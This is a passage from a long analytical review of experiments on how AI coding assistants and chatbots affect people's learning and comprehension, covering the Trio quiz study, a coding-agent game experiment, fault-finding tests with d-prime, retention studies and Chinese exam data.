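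That conclusion doesn't follow because, as with the Othello players who thought aloud, people chose how to use the assistant. A developer who already understood asynchronous programming could ask a precise conceptual question and write the rest, while one who was lost had more reason to hand over the work. Somebody who asked questions during the first task may have given up on the second because the first had gone badly. It is also unfair, as in the Othello study, to compare the best of one group with the whole of the other.

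The groups are also tiny. If one of the two people in the top row had scored 30 points lower, that row's average would have been 71% instead of 86%. According to Anthropic's summary, the analysis does not establish a causal link between these patterns and learning.

One comparison is evidence against a simple explanation based on time or typing. Nine AI users pasted the assistant's code and nine others typed it out by hand. Those who typed it took longer but did no better on the quiz. These users also chose their own method, but if copying code by hand taught people much, those who did it would probably have scored at least somewhat higher.

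### Criticisms of the experiment

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the two conditions were too different to compare. It says the AI group had help with syntax, while the other group worked under a time limit without the tools programmers normally use, such as code completion, which suggests the rest of a line as someone types. The reviewer inferred from the syntax problems in pilot D that code completion was missing.

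This is a reasonable objection to the comparison of task times. Worse tools and more stress seem less likely to have raised the other group's quiz scores, unless the struggle itself taught them something. If it did, the result may not apply as well to ordinary work, where a developer with good tools and no chatbot might meet fewer errors than these participants did, and so learn less from them.

The same post objects that a teacher would normally test again after some time, and perhaps set another task. Shen and Tamkin accept both points. Their participants took the quiz right after working for at most an hour, and they suggest that future studies use a new programming task as the test. Answering questions about Trio without looking anything up also differs from building something with it. One participant who worked without AI thought they would have done much better if they could have looked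 at their own code, as a developer at work could.

The incentives were also unusual, because nobody needed Trio the following week and the fee didn't depend on how much people learned. One AI user said the time limit had made them put less effort than usual into understanding the library. People who expect to maintain what they build may use an assistant more carefully, although many workplaces also reward speed.

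In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke agrees that people learn less when an assistant writes their code, but argues that they may learn more overall if they get through more tasks. The AI group's quiz scores were about three quarters of the others', so its members would need to complete roughly a third more tasks in the same time to learn as much. Saving two minutes in 25 allows only about 9% more. Goedecke calculates that AI users who didn't retype code were 25% faster, which is closer to the third needed. But both groups must have gotten some points from guessing or earlier knowledge, so the AI group probably learned less than three quarters as much as the others. The argument also holds only if knowing a little about several libraries can make up for not knowing one well.

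Goedecke also asks why the researchers used GPT-4o, which was already an old model. The model's age matters less here than it did in Turkey, where GPT-4 often gave wrong answers, because GPT-4o could write correct code for both tasks. More importantly, many developers now use coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, but they tested only a chat assistant.

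InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* reports another reaction, that the experiment concerns people learning a new library and not programmers in general. This is correct, and the result doesn't apply to a developer who has used Trio for years and asks an assistant for a routine function.

### Similar experiments with programmers

Other studies do not consistently find a loss this large. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten earlier studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants in total. It used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. When students could not use AI in the final test, those who had learned with it scored about the same as those who hadn't (g = −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). When the AI group could keep using it, they scored much higher (g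 = 0.76), but this figure mixes what they learned with the advantage of having the assistant during the test.

On the same scale, Shen and Tamkin's result would be about −0.73, well below that average. But the studies in the meta-analysis differed greatly, and a typical study's true effect may lie half a standard deviation above or below the average. Most of the studies covered school or university courses, some lasting over ten weeks, and only four of the ten were experiments. A large loss among developers told to rush through a new library could therefore be real but unusual.

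The closest match is *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), with 55 students. On a recall test right after a programming session, students who had used AI scored 0.41, compared with 0.53 for those who hadn't (p = 0.010). The effect size was about 0.7, nearly the same as Shen and Tamkin's. However, the AI group had spent less time on the session, about 16 minutes compared with 24. A student can remember a line of code without knowing what it does, so the recall result supports the finding about learning in general more than the one about debugging.

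InfoQ describes the results of another study as nearly identical. Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič followed 32 undergraduates at the University of Maribor for ten weeks in 2024 as they learned React, a library for building web pages. Students who used language models more for writing and debugging code got lower final grades, while using them for explanations had no significant negative association with grades. This resembles the six patterns and has the same weakness, since students may ask for more code because they are already struggling.

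### Planting faults among sound work

Most tests of how well people understand code ask them to answer questions, predict a program's output, write summaries or give ratings, according to *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026). A test that only asks people to find errors takes more preparation, because the tester has to start with correct work and plant faults in some of it to know what there is to find. One such fault could be the spreadsheet formula =$A$2*B$1, which repeats the first row of a multiplication table when copied down.

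A planted change is not always a fault. As Cleo pointed out, a table with one column of answers doesn't need the dollar sign before the A. The tester should check that each change produces a wrong result and that the sheets meant to be sound have no faults.

The test must include sheets without faults because anyone can find every faulty sheet by flagging all of them. Suppose a tester prepares twenty sheets, ten with faults and ten without, and asks two people to flag the faulty ones.

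| | Faulty sheets flagged | Sound sheets flagged | Right decisions | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 11 of 20 | 0.44 |
| Eva | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 1.81 |

Dan flags nearly everything, which mostly explains his high score on the faulty sheets. If the tester had used only those sheets, Dan would have ranked first.

D-prime, usually written d′, separates the ability to tell faulty work from sound work from the readiness to flag things. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each sheet makes a person more or less suspicious and that they flag it when their suspicion passes some threshold. Their suspicion of the faulty sheets varies along one bell curve, and their suspicion of the sound sheets along another with the same spread. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

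d′ = z(share of faulty items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Since 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, z(0.9) is 1.28. d′ is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 for Dan and 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8, for Eva. Someone who flags sheets at random scores 0 on average, however many they flag.

The formula also predicts that Dan, with a d-prime of 0.44, would catch about two of the ten faulty sheets if he became as cautious as Eva and flagged only one sound sheet in ten. If Eva became as suspicious as Dan, she would catch nearly all ten.

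In real work, fewer than half of the sheets are usually faulty. If 50 of 1,000 sheets were faulty, Dan would flag 805 sheets, including 45 of the faulty ones, and Eva would flag 130, including 35 of the faulty ones. An employer for whom a missed fault would be serious might still prefer Dan's threshold, but would have to pay someone to recheck 760 sound sheets.

D-prime is easy to confuse with Cohen's d because both express a difference in standard deviations. Cohen's d compares two groups of people, using the standard deviation of their scores. D-prime compares one person's suspicion of two kinds of item, using the standard deviation of that suspicion from item to item. A study can use both. If people who practised with AI had an average d-prime of 1.2, people who practised alone had 1.6, and the standard deviation within each group was 0.8, Cohen's d for the difference would be 0.5.

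Twenty sheets are too few for a precise score. Each d-prime in the table has a margin of error of about 1.3 in either direction, so even Dan and Eva might differ less than they seem to. The formula also fails when someone flags all or none of one kind of item, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged items and 1 to each total.

Someone might flag the right sheet only because its column widths are odd, so the tester should also ask for a diagnosis and score it separately. Someone who can explain the cause ("the dollar sign before the 2 keeps the formula on the first row"), not just the symptom ("every row is the same"), is more likely to recognise the fault in a sheet where the symptom is less obvious. Shen and Tamkin's quiz scores don't show how often people would have suspected code that was fine.

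In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) counted both the faults participants found and their false alarms. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short program alone, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They varied the number so that participants couldn't stop at an expected total. Some faults shifted a number by one, while others reversed a condition or changed a plus to a minus.

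| Program | Faults found | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 3 of 127 |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 4 of 116 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 17 of 134 |

Wrong markings were about equally rare in the first two rows, so participants did not find more faults in their own code just by marking more lines. They also found each fault faster in the code they had written alone (p = 0.043). But every program contained faults, so the experiment did not measure how often people would mark faults in a program that had none.

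It is also unclear how much of this was understanding. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had produced with AI. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall. Five participants said the mistakes they had made while programming later helped them know where to look, which fits the idea that errors teach debugging. To separate this kind of knowledge from memory, a tester has to plant the faults in a variant of the program that no participant has seen.

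## Questions about one's own work after using a coding agent

The Trio quiz tested knowledge of a library, so a developer could do badly on it and still know their own two programs well. People who build something with an assistant often care more about what they built. A spreadsheet user who updates the same budget every month needs to know which cell holds the tax rate and which totals depend on it, though this won't help with anyone else's budget.

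Programming teachers can test whether students understand the code they hand in by asking them about it. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021), in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, point out that students sometimes produce working code they don't understand, for instance by adapting a template or by trial and error. They suggest that once a program passes its tests, software should generate questions about it for the student who wrote it. Coding agents make such questions more useful, because an agent can write the whole program.

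### A game built with an agent or a chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students at two American colleges questions like these. The students had up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web version of tic-tac-toe on a 5 by 5 board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The page had to show whose turn it was and who had won.

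Half the students, chosen at random, used a coding agent that edited their files directly and summarised its changes. They could accept or reject its edits. The comparison group used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write most of the game themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers chose a restricted chatbot over no AI because people often break a ban on AI, as participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

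The agent users finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked every game against 15 rules. To check its marking, two of the researchers marked 20 games. They agreed with each other on 98% of the rules, and Gemini's agreement with one of them was almost perfect (kappa 0.96). This kappa may be slightly too high, since the researchers tried five models and kept the one with the highest.

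### Twelve questions from each student's code

The students then answered twelve questions about their own programs, which they could no longer see. Nobody had told them to expect this. GPT-5.2 helped to write the questions from each student's code, and there were three of each of these types:

- **Names:** The student picks out the functions, page elements or style rules that exist in their program from a list that includes invented ones.
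- **Own code:** The student sees two snippets that do the same thing and says which one is theirs.
- **Purpose:** The student sees a snippet from their program and says what it is for.
- **Effect of a change:** The student sees a snippet and predicts what would happen if part of it changed. For example, the program finds the line that announces whose turn it is by its label, "status". If someone relabels the line "game-status" and changes nothing else, the line never updates.

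Students might guess the answers if the invented options look artificial. As a check, two students answered 12 questions of the first two types about code they had never seen. They got 38% right, and random guessing would give 50%, so they don't seem to have found any clues. But the sample is so small that the true figure could be nearly 60%, even if each student answered all 12.

The check doesn't address another possible bias. In the questions about students' own code, a language model wrote the wrong snippet. Agent users therefore chose between two machine-written snippets, while chatbot users often chose between their own writing and a machine's. Balepur and colleagues told the model to match the student's style, but some chatbot users may still have picked the snippet that looked human. The researchers could test for this by asking strangers to guess the right snippets and comparing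 their scores on the two groups' programs.

### What the agent users didn't know

Comprehension was much lower in the agent group, with an effect size above 0.80. These are the average scores for each type of question:

| Question type | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Own code | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Purpose | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Effect of a change | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

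The largest difference, in recognising one's own code, is the least worrying because these questions mainly test memory for wording. The agent users did little better than chance, but both snippets in each pair worked equally well. Our spreadsheet user could understand the multiplication table perfectly and still forget whether they had typed =$A2*B$1 or =B$1*$A2.

The purpose questions are better evidence that the agent users understood less, because students had the snippet in front of them and didn't need to remember how it was written. The agent users still scored 23 points lower on these questions.

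Asking students to predict the effect of a change comes closest to testing transferable understanding, and the two groups scored the same on these questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how their website behaved but not its code. The first explanation doesn't fit well, since both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong. Students may also have worked out the answers from the snippet using what they already knew about web programming, which an hour with either tool would hardly have changed. With three questions per person, the study could also have missed a real difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from 18 points worse to 16 points better for the agent group.

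The scoring probably favoured the chatbot group a little, because students weren't asked about parts of the game they hadn't attempted. A chatbot user who ran out of time before writing the board display lost no marks for it, whereas an agent user usually had a complete game and had to answer questions about all of it.

Agent users seemed to know that they understood less. They rated their understanding of their code lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups, students who gave higher ratings tended to score higher. Most students still preferred the agent. The ratings were more accurate than the illusion of explanatory depth would suggest, perhaps because the students were judging a program they had just made rather than a mechanism they had known about for years.

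Among the agent users, those who approved changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the twelve questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another prompt. The first group had also done better on a web programming quiz before the experiment, so the difference doesn't show that reviewing taught them more. They still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

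### Extending a program that already works

The students next had 20 minutes to extend their games. They had to let players win by taking all four corners, colour the two players' symbols differently, and add a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, so this was a withdrawal test for the agent group, who first had five minutes to get used to the chatbot. Only 16% of the students said they had expected a task like this.

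The agent users seemed to know little about their code, but they scored about 4 points out of 100 higher than the chatbot users, after adjustment for the earlier quiz. The interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment doesn't show which group did better.

The agent users had an advantage because they started the extension with better programs. Six of its twelve marking rules count as failed if the game has no working turns or no way to detect a win. A student whose game lacked either had to write it first, within the same 20 minutes. This is an inherited-work confound, in which the assistant raises people's test scores by improving the work they start with, whatever they have learned. Similarly, a user who starts with a finished budget will probably add a column sooner than one who starts with a half-empty sheet, even if the first user understands less about spreadsheets.

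The twelve questions may also have helped the agent group. Lehtinen and colleagues expect questions about a student's program to prompt students to explain the code to themselves and learn more deeply, so answering them probably affected the understanding being measured (probe reactivity). The questions showed students important parts of their own code just before they had to change it. Most chatbot users had written those parts themselves, but some agent users may have been reading them for the first time. Since everyone answered the questions, we can't tell from this experiment how the agent users would have done without them.

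### Adjusting for something the agent changed

Balepur and colleagues dealt with the unequal starting points by adjusting for how well each student's first game had met the requirements. The agent group's small lead then became a deficit, which they take as a sign that the lead came from better starting code rather than better understanding.

The first half of that explanation is plausible, but the adjustment can itself distort the result. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias a result in either direction and by any amount. Suppose a civics class makes many students more interested in politics and more likely to vote. If a researcher compares only students with little interest, those who took the class will mostly be people whom nothing would have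 interested, so the class may seem to have reduced voting. Montgomery and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 35 of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals.

The same thing could happen with the games. In this invented example, half of each group are strong programmers and half are weaker. Everyone using the agent finishes the game, but in the chatbot group only the strong programmers finish. The percentages are scores on the extension task.

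| | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Strong programmers | 80% (finished game) | 80% (finished game) |
| Weaker programmers | 50% (finished game) | 30% (unfinished game) |
| Whole group | 65% | 55% |
| Only those with a finished game | 65% | 80% |

The agent does no harm here. Strong programmers score 80% with either tool, and weaker ones score lower with the chatbot only because they start from an unfinished game. Yet when the researcher compares people with equally good games, the agent group goes from 10 points ahead to 15 points behind. This happens because finishing the game takes skill with the chatbot but not with the agent, so the comparison is between strong programmers who used the chatbot and a mix of strong and weaker programmers who used the agent.

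The real students fit this pattern. Those who did better on the earlier quiz built better games with the chatbot, but not with the agent. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for quiz scores, which should remove some of the bias. But the quiz had only twelve multiple-choice questions, so it can't have measured everything that makes someone good at building a website.

The researchers also tried to divide the agent's effect on the extension task into parts. By their estimate, better starting code raised scores by 18 points, lower comprehension reduced them by 20, and everything else added about 6. This would explain why the groups' scores ended up so close. However, they randomised the tool but not comprehension. Students who are good at web programming will do well on both the questions and the extension, so some of the 20 points may reflect skill they already had.

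### Starting everyone from working code

A cleaner experiment would bring every student's program to a working state before the extension task. After the first task, the researchers could test each game, fix any unmet requirements with as few changes as possible, and give students in both groups the same few minutes to read the result. The researchers would then not have to adjust for the quality of the first attempt.

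With the repairs, some chatbot users would have to extend code they hadn't written. Researchers could instead let students keep working until their own programs pass the tests. Slower students would then spend longer with their code, and those who never finished would drop out. If most of the dropouts came from the chatbot group, strong programmers would make up a larger share of those left in it, as in the invented example.

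A simpler test gives everyone the same finished program to modify. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners attempted a programming task with or without Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code. Both groups then modified the same working solution without AI. The Codex group scored 66% and the other group 58%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The confidence interval, calculated from the published results, runs from about 4 points worse to 20 points better for the Codex group. Differences in the quality of the starting code can't explain this result, but the test doesn't measure how well people know a program they made.

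Researchers could keep people's own programs in the test by also giving each program to a stranger, since the strangers' scores show how hard each kind of program is to extend. Suppose authors score 70% and strangers 65% when extending agent-built programs, and authors score 70% and strangers 50% on handwritten ones. Both groups of authors do equally well, but the agent users know barely more about their programs than strangers do, while people who wrote theirs by hand know much more. This method needs twice as many people, and it still works badly if some programs are so incomplete that neither person can get far.

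In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) have already tested the half of this design in which strangers extend the code. They had professional developers add a feature to a web application, some with AI assistance and some without. They then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 other developers, who extended it without AI. They found no significant difference in completion time or final code quality. With 75 people, they could reliably detect only fairly large effects (about 0.66), and they ran the study in late 2024, before agents were common. They used only code that had passed its tests, so the result suggests that AI assistance does not make working code much easier or harder to extend. If that also holds for agents, the agent users' advantage in the extension task probably came from having more complete games.

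### Finding faults in programs that passed their tests

The fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closer to the cleaner design. The researchers planted faults only after all of a participant's programs worked. If a participant's code failed the researchers' tests, they saw one example of the expected output and tried again. Each participant also searched for faults in all three kinds of program (written alone, produced with AI and unseen), so the comparison doesn't depend on two groups being equally skilled.

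Participants needed about 33 seconds per fault in code they had written alone, 42 seconds in code they had produced with an AI chatbot, and 87 seconds in code they had never seen. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for experience and differences between the tasks. Participants also found the largest share of faults in code they had written alone and the smallest share in unseen code. On this measure, their advantage over unseen code was about three fifths as large for AI-assisted code as for code they had written alone.

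The loss looks milder than in the game experiment, perhaps because participants had to describe the problem to a chatbot and fit its answer into their project, whereas Balepur and colleagues' agent edited the files itself. Each program was also a single function, such as one that calculates an invoice, rather than a whole website. The tests differed too, since someone can notice that a plus should be a minus without remembering how they wrote the line.

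Self-ratings would hardly have revealed the difference. Of the 33 participants whose ratings Oertel and colleagues could analyse, 18 rated their understanding of both programs equally, 12 rated it higher for the one they had written alone, and 3 rated it higher for the AI-assisted one. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for both.

Using AI saved participants about ten minutes of programming on average and added half a minute to their search for faults. They also missed more of the faults in the AI-assisted code. The time saved may still make AI worthwhile for programs this small, but in real work a missed fault could easily waste more than ten minutes.

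Two programs can pass the same tests and still differ in how easy they are to check. One may be longer or use unfamiliar functions, and some participants complained about both in the AI's code. The experimenter also planted the faults after watching each person work, and so knew which programs contained the AI's code. A second person without that knowledge could choose where to put the faults.

### Knowing a program and knowing how to program

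Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding, which is the ability to reason about and work with one's own code, from learning, which is acquiring skills that can be used elsewhere. A person can have either without the other. Someone who takes over a colleague's budget spreadsheet may know how dollar signs work in formulas but not where the tax rate is, while the colleague who built it with an agent may know every cell but be unable to build another.

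Most of the tests in these experiments draw on both:

| Test | Knowledge of one's own program | General skill |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising one's own names and snippets | Mostly this, as memory | A little |
| Explaining what a snippet is for | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Some | Probably more |
| Extending one's own program | Yes | Yes, along with the quality of the starting code |
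| Finding faults in one's own program | Yes | Yes |
| Finding faults in an unseen program | No | Yes |
| The Trio quiz | No | Yes, for one library |

*Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025), which concerns a language designed for beginners, reports that questions about students' own code usually test comprehension rather than the ability to apply the knowledge. The paper also cites evidence that students who answer such questions correctly tend to be more successful. That could be because understanding one's own program builds skill, but skilled students also find their own code easier to understand. In both groups of the game experiment, students who had done better on the earlier quiz answered more of the twelve questions correctly.

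In the fault-finding experiment, a person's score on the unseen program depends on general skill, so how much better they do on their own program shows what they know about that program in particular. The score on the unseen program doesn't show whether working with AI changed their skill, because everyone worked both with and without AI before the test.

The game experiment could have measured that, since each student used only one tool. Balepur and colleagues prepared 24 questions on web programming and gave each student 12 at the start, partly to save the rest for a later study testing what people had learned. If the agent users did as well as the chatbot users on the remaining questions, they would have lost familiarity with one small game but no general skill that the quiz can measure. Giving both groups the same new task, such as adding a timer to an unfamiliar game, would test whether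 students could also use that skill.

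## Waiting a week or two years before testing

Most of the tests described so far took place within minutes of the assisted work, although the health-claims study waited about eight days. How fast people forget what they have learned depends partly on how they learned it, so a test on the same day can favour a method that leaves them remembering less later.

Roediger and Karpicke demonstrated this in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). Students read a short passage and then either read it again or spent the same time writing down whatever they could remember of it. They got no feedback. This is how much of the passage they recalled on a final test:

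| Time until the final test | Read the passage twice | Read it once, then recalled it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

A researcher who stopped after five minutes would have recommended rereading.

The experiment also shows why forgetting is hard to measure. The gap between two groups after a week is the gap they had at the end of practice plus any difference in how much they forgot afterwards. A researcher needs scores from both times to separate the two. But the early test gives students practice at recalling the material, which slows forgetting. Roediger and Karpicke avoided this by testing different students at each delay.

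### Three days after reading with a chatbot

Hofman's *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning* describes an experiment by Microsoft Research and Cambridge University Press & Assessment. Over 400 students at seven secondary schools in England each studied two short history passages. They read one with the help of a language model and took notes on the other, and some students also had the model when taking notes. Three days later, they took a short test on what they remembered and understood. Students did better when they had taken notes, with or without the model, than when they had used only the model.

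This doesn't show that the model harmed anyone's learning, because students always had the model, notes or both. A test of whether the model helped at all would need some students to read a passage with neither. Note-taking is also a strong baseline, since it makes students choose what matters and put it in their own words.

The test may have missed some of what the students learned. According to Hofman, over 90% used the model to understand the text better, and many asked about things the passage left out, such as why America was afraid of communism. The test covered only the passage, so students got no marks for learning more about the Cold War. About a quarter of those who could both use the model and take notes copied the model's text into their notes, so they probably lost some of the benefit of writing notes themselves. Many students found the model more helpful than note-taking, although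 their scores suggested that note-taking helped more.

### A gain that shrank in a week

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI access raised later scores. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A random half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and about 70% of them used it. The other half could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Proctors watched both groups.

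Everyone then took a five-question test without any resources. A week later they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again unaided. Nobody had told them to expect more tests.

| Test | Average without AI | Gain from AI access | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 |
| One week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 |

The gain fell by almost half in points but by only a quarter in standard deviations, because scores varied less on the second test, with a standard deviation of about 19 points instead of 26. This may be partly because the second test had ten questions instead of five, and luck tends to even out over more questions.

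Chance could easily explain the difference between the two gains (p = 0.32) and, less easily, the one-week gain itself (p = 0.068). The 95% confidence interval for the one-week gain, calculated from its p-value, runs from just below zero to about 8 points. Estimates this uncertain can change when researchers revise their analysis. In a March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes gave the one-week gain as 0.27 standard deviations in one place and 0.20 in another.

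The later test was the better measure in one respect, because Contractor and Reyes found no rule-breaking on it. On the first test, students with AI access were more likely to break the rules, and they estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the first gain. If the true gain on the first day was nearer 6 points, about two thirds of it remained a week later. The AI group also scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the overall quality of their unaided essays.

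The researchers used the chat logs to sort the AI users. About 61% used it as a tutor, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the writing, and 27% did both. The gains lasted for those who used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This fading is at most weak evidence, because 9% of the AI users is only about seven students, and the students chose how to use the AI.

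The random assignment does show that access to an ordinary chatbot helped these students on average, at least on the first day. A plausible reason is that the AI group spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. Nobody could leave early, and both groups spent about as long on the task. At home, some of the AI group might have let ChatGPT write the essay and then stopped.

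### Six weeks after a presentation

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave 120 business undergraduates in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. They could stop preparing whenever they liked. He randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to use any chatbot. After 45 days he invited them back without saying why and gave them a test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5%, an effect size of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

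The ChatGPT group studied for 3.2 hours on average and the others for 5.8. Barcaui adjusts for study time, still finds a gap of 6.5 points, and interprets this as a separate effect of AI. But using ChatGPT changed how long people studied, so the adjustment has the same flaw as adjusting for the quality of the students' games in the coding-agent experiment. The unadjusted gap of 11 points is more useful because it includes any effect of studying for less time.

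Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the experiment can't show this because nobody took a test at the end of the two weeks. Barcaui drew the forgetting curves by assuming that both groups started at 100%. If the ChatGPT group would already have scored 11 points lower on the day of the presentation, the two groups may have forgotten equally fast.

The paper also leaves unclear how closely the test matched what the students had studied. Barcaui writes that each student prepared one topic, while the test drew evenly on all of them. Most questions would then have covered topics that a student knew only from classmates' presentations, if at all. Preparing one topic differently seems unlikely to change a student's whole score by 11 points. Elsewhere the paper says that every student studied all the topics, which would make the gap easier to believe.

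### Two years in a Chinese county

Researchers would struggle to keep a random half of a group of teenagers away from chatbots for two years. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) instead used records of students who decided for themselves whether to use AI. The education bureau of a county in central China supplied 30 months of exam and homework data for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. A survey in June 2025 asked the students when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% said they had already used it.

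About six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

These percentages are shares of the average score among students who weren't yet using AI. If that average were 70 marks out of 100, a 20% loss would be 14 marks. The loss is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 8th percentile. It is so large in standard deviations partly because the researchers averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. A student who is weak in one subject is often stronger in another, so these averages vary less between students than marks in a single subject do. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations.

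The loss in the Turkish experiment was only about 0.2 standard deviations, and the Chinese loss in mathematics was about four times as large. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20% is close to the Turkish 17%, but the similarity between the percentages is misleading.

### Comparing students who start at different times

The Chinese estimates rely on staggered adoption, meaning that students started using AI in different months. For students who started in October 2024, for example, the calculation goes like this:

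1. Measure how much their average exam score changed between September 2024, the month before they started, and March 2025.
2. Measure the change over the same months among students who had still not used AI by June 2025.
3. Subtract the never-users' change from the October starters' change.
4. Repeat this for every other starting month, then average the results for students who had been using AI for equally long.

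Suppose scores are scaled so that 100 is the average for students not using AI. If the October starters' score fell from 101 to 82 while the never-users' score rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect is −19 − 1, or −20 points.

Comparing changes removes any lasting difference between the groups, such as ability. Subtracting the never-users' change removes anything that affected everyone, such as an unusually hard exam in March. The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if both groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This is the parallel-trends assumption. It would fail if, for instance, students who lost interest in school in October started using AI for homework and stopped revising. The calculation would then count the whole decline as an effect of AI.

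Strömberg and colleagues answer this objection well. In the ten months before students started using AI, their scores changed almost exactly as the never-users' scores did. Drops this large were also extremely rare without AI. Only five students who weren't using it fell by more than 20% over six months. If loss of interest often caused such drops, the records for 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI, should show many more of them. Teachers didn't create the loss by changing their own exams either, because it was about 23% on exams that students took across the county.

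The starting dates are a weaker point. Students reported them in June 2025, sometimes years after they had started, although teachers had told them to look up their registration dates. The earliest dates look odd because the study estimates a loss of about 25% in early 2023 for students who had started five months before, in September or October 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Doubao, one of the county's most popular tools, in August 2023. A few students may have found earlier, much less capable tools. The losses may have developed at a different speed if the dates are wrong, or something besides AI may have lowered these students' scores if the dates are right. Few students started that early, so this problem doesn't undermine the main 20% estimate.

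The loss is also larger than the missing homework time would suggest. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their study time. They suggest that students outsourced smaller tasks that the records don't cover. Citing Roediger and Karpicke, they also argue that homework works like a practice test, so it teaches more per hour than other study and helps students absorb later lessons. Both explanations are plausible, but the data can't confirm either.

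The losses were concentrated among users who finished their homework faster than almost any non-user. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users took less than 50 minutes per assignment. Users who took as long as non-users got similar exam scores, even though their higher homework scores suggest they did use AI. They had been about average before they started using AI, so they weren't simply better students. But they may have had stricter parents or more interest in learning, either of which could lead to both more time on homework and better exam scores.

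### Entrance exams and continued use

The two-year results come from the exams that decide entry to senior high school (the Zhongkao) and college (the Gaokao). Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the Zhongkao and 18% lower on the Gaokao. Across all users, many of whom had started recently, scores were about 7% lower on each exam.

The delay likely occurs because entrance exams cover several years of work. If a student starts outsourcing homework in January, the monthly exams soon cover almost nothing but material taught since then, while everything the student learned before January still counts on an entrance exam.

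The entrance exams also test transfer better. Monthly exams often resemble the homework, while an entrance exam may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use. Long-term users lost at least as much on the entrance exams as on the monthly ones, so their difficulties went beyond failing to learn the methods in recent homework.

But this evidence is weaker than that from the monthly exams. Students sit each entrance exam only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether their results on it were already diverging before they used AI. Students with two years of use by June 2025 had started by June 2023, when few students in the county used AI and the reported start dates are most doubtful.

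The Chinese students kept using AI during the two years, so that period isn't a retention interval like the week at Middlebury. Their growing loss on the entrance exams could come entirely from failing to learn new material, rather than from forgetting old material faster. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies underestimate the long-run harm of AI. That may be true of habitual use, but it doesn't follow that the measured harm from a single assisted session grows with the delay before testing.

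### Word problems and graphs

Researchers can also study long-term effects by comparing types of problem instead of types of student. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) did this with data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but for a graphing problem they have to upload a screenshot and then still draw the graph in ALEKS.

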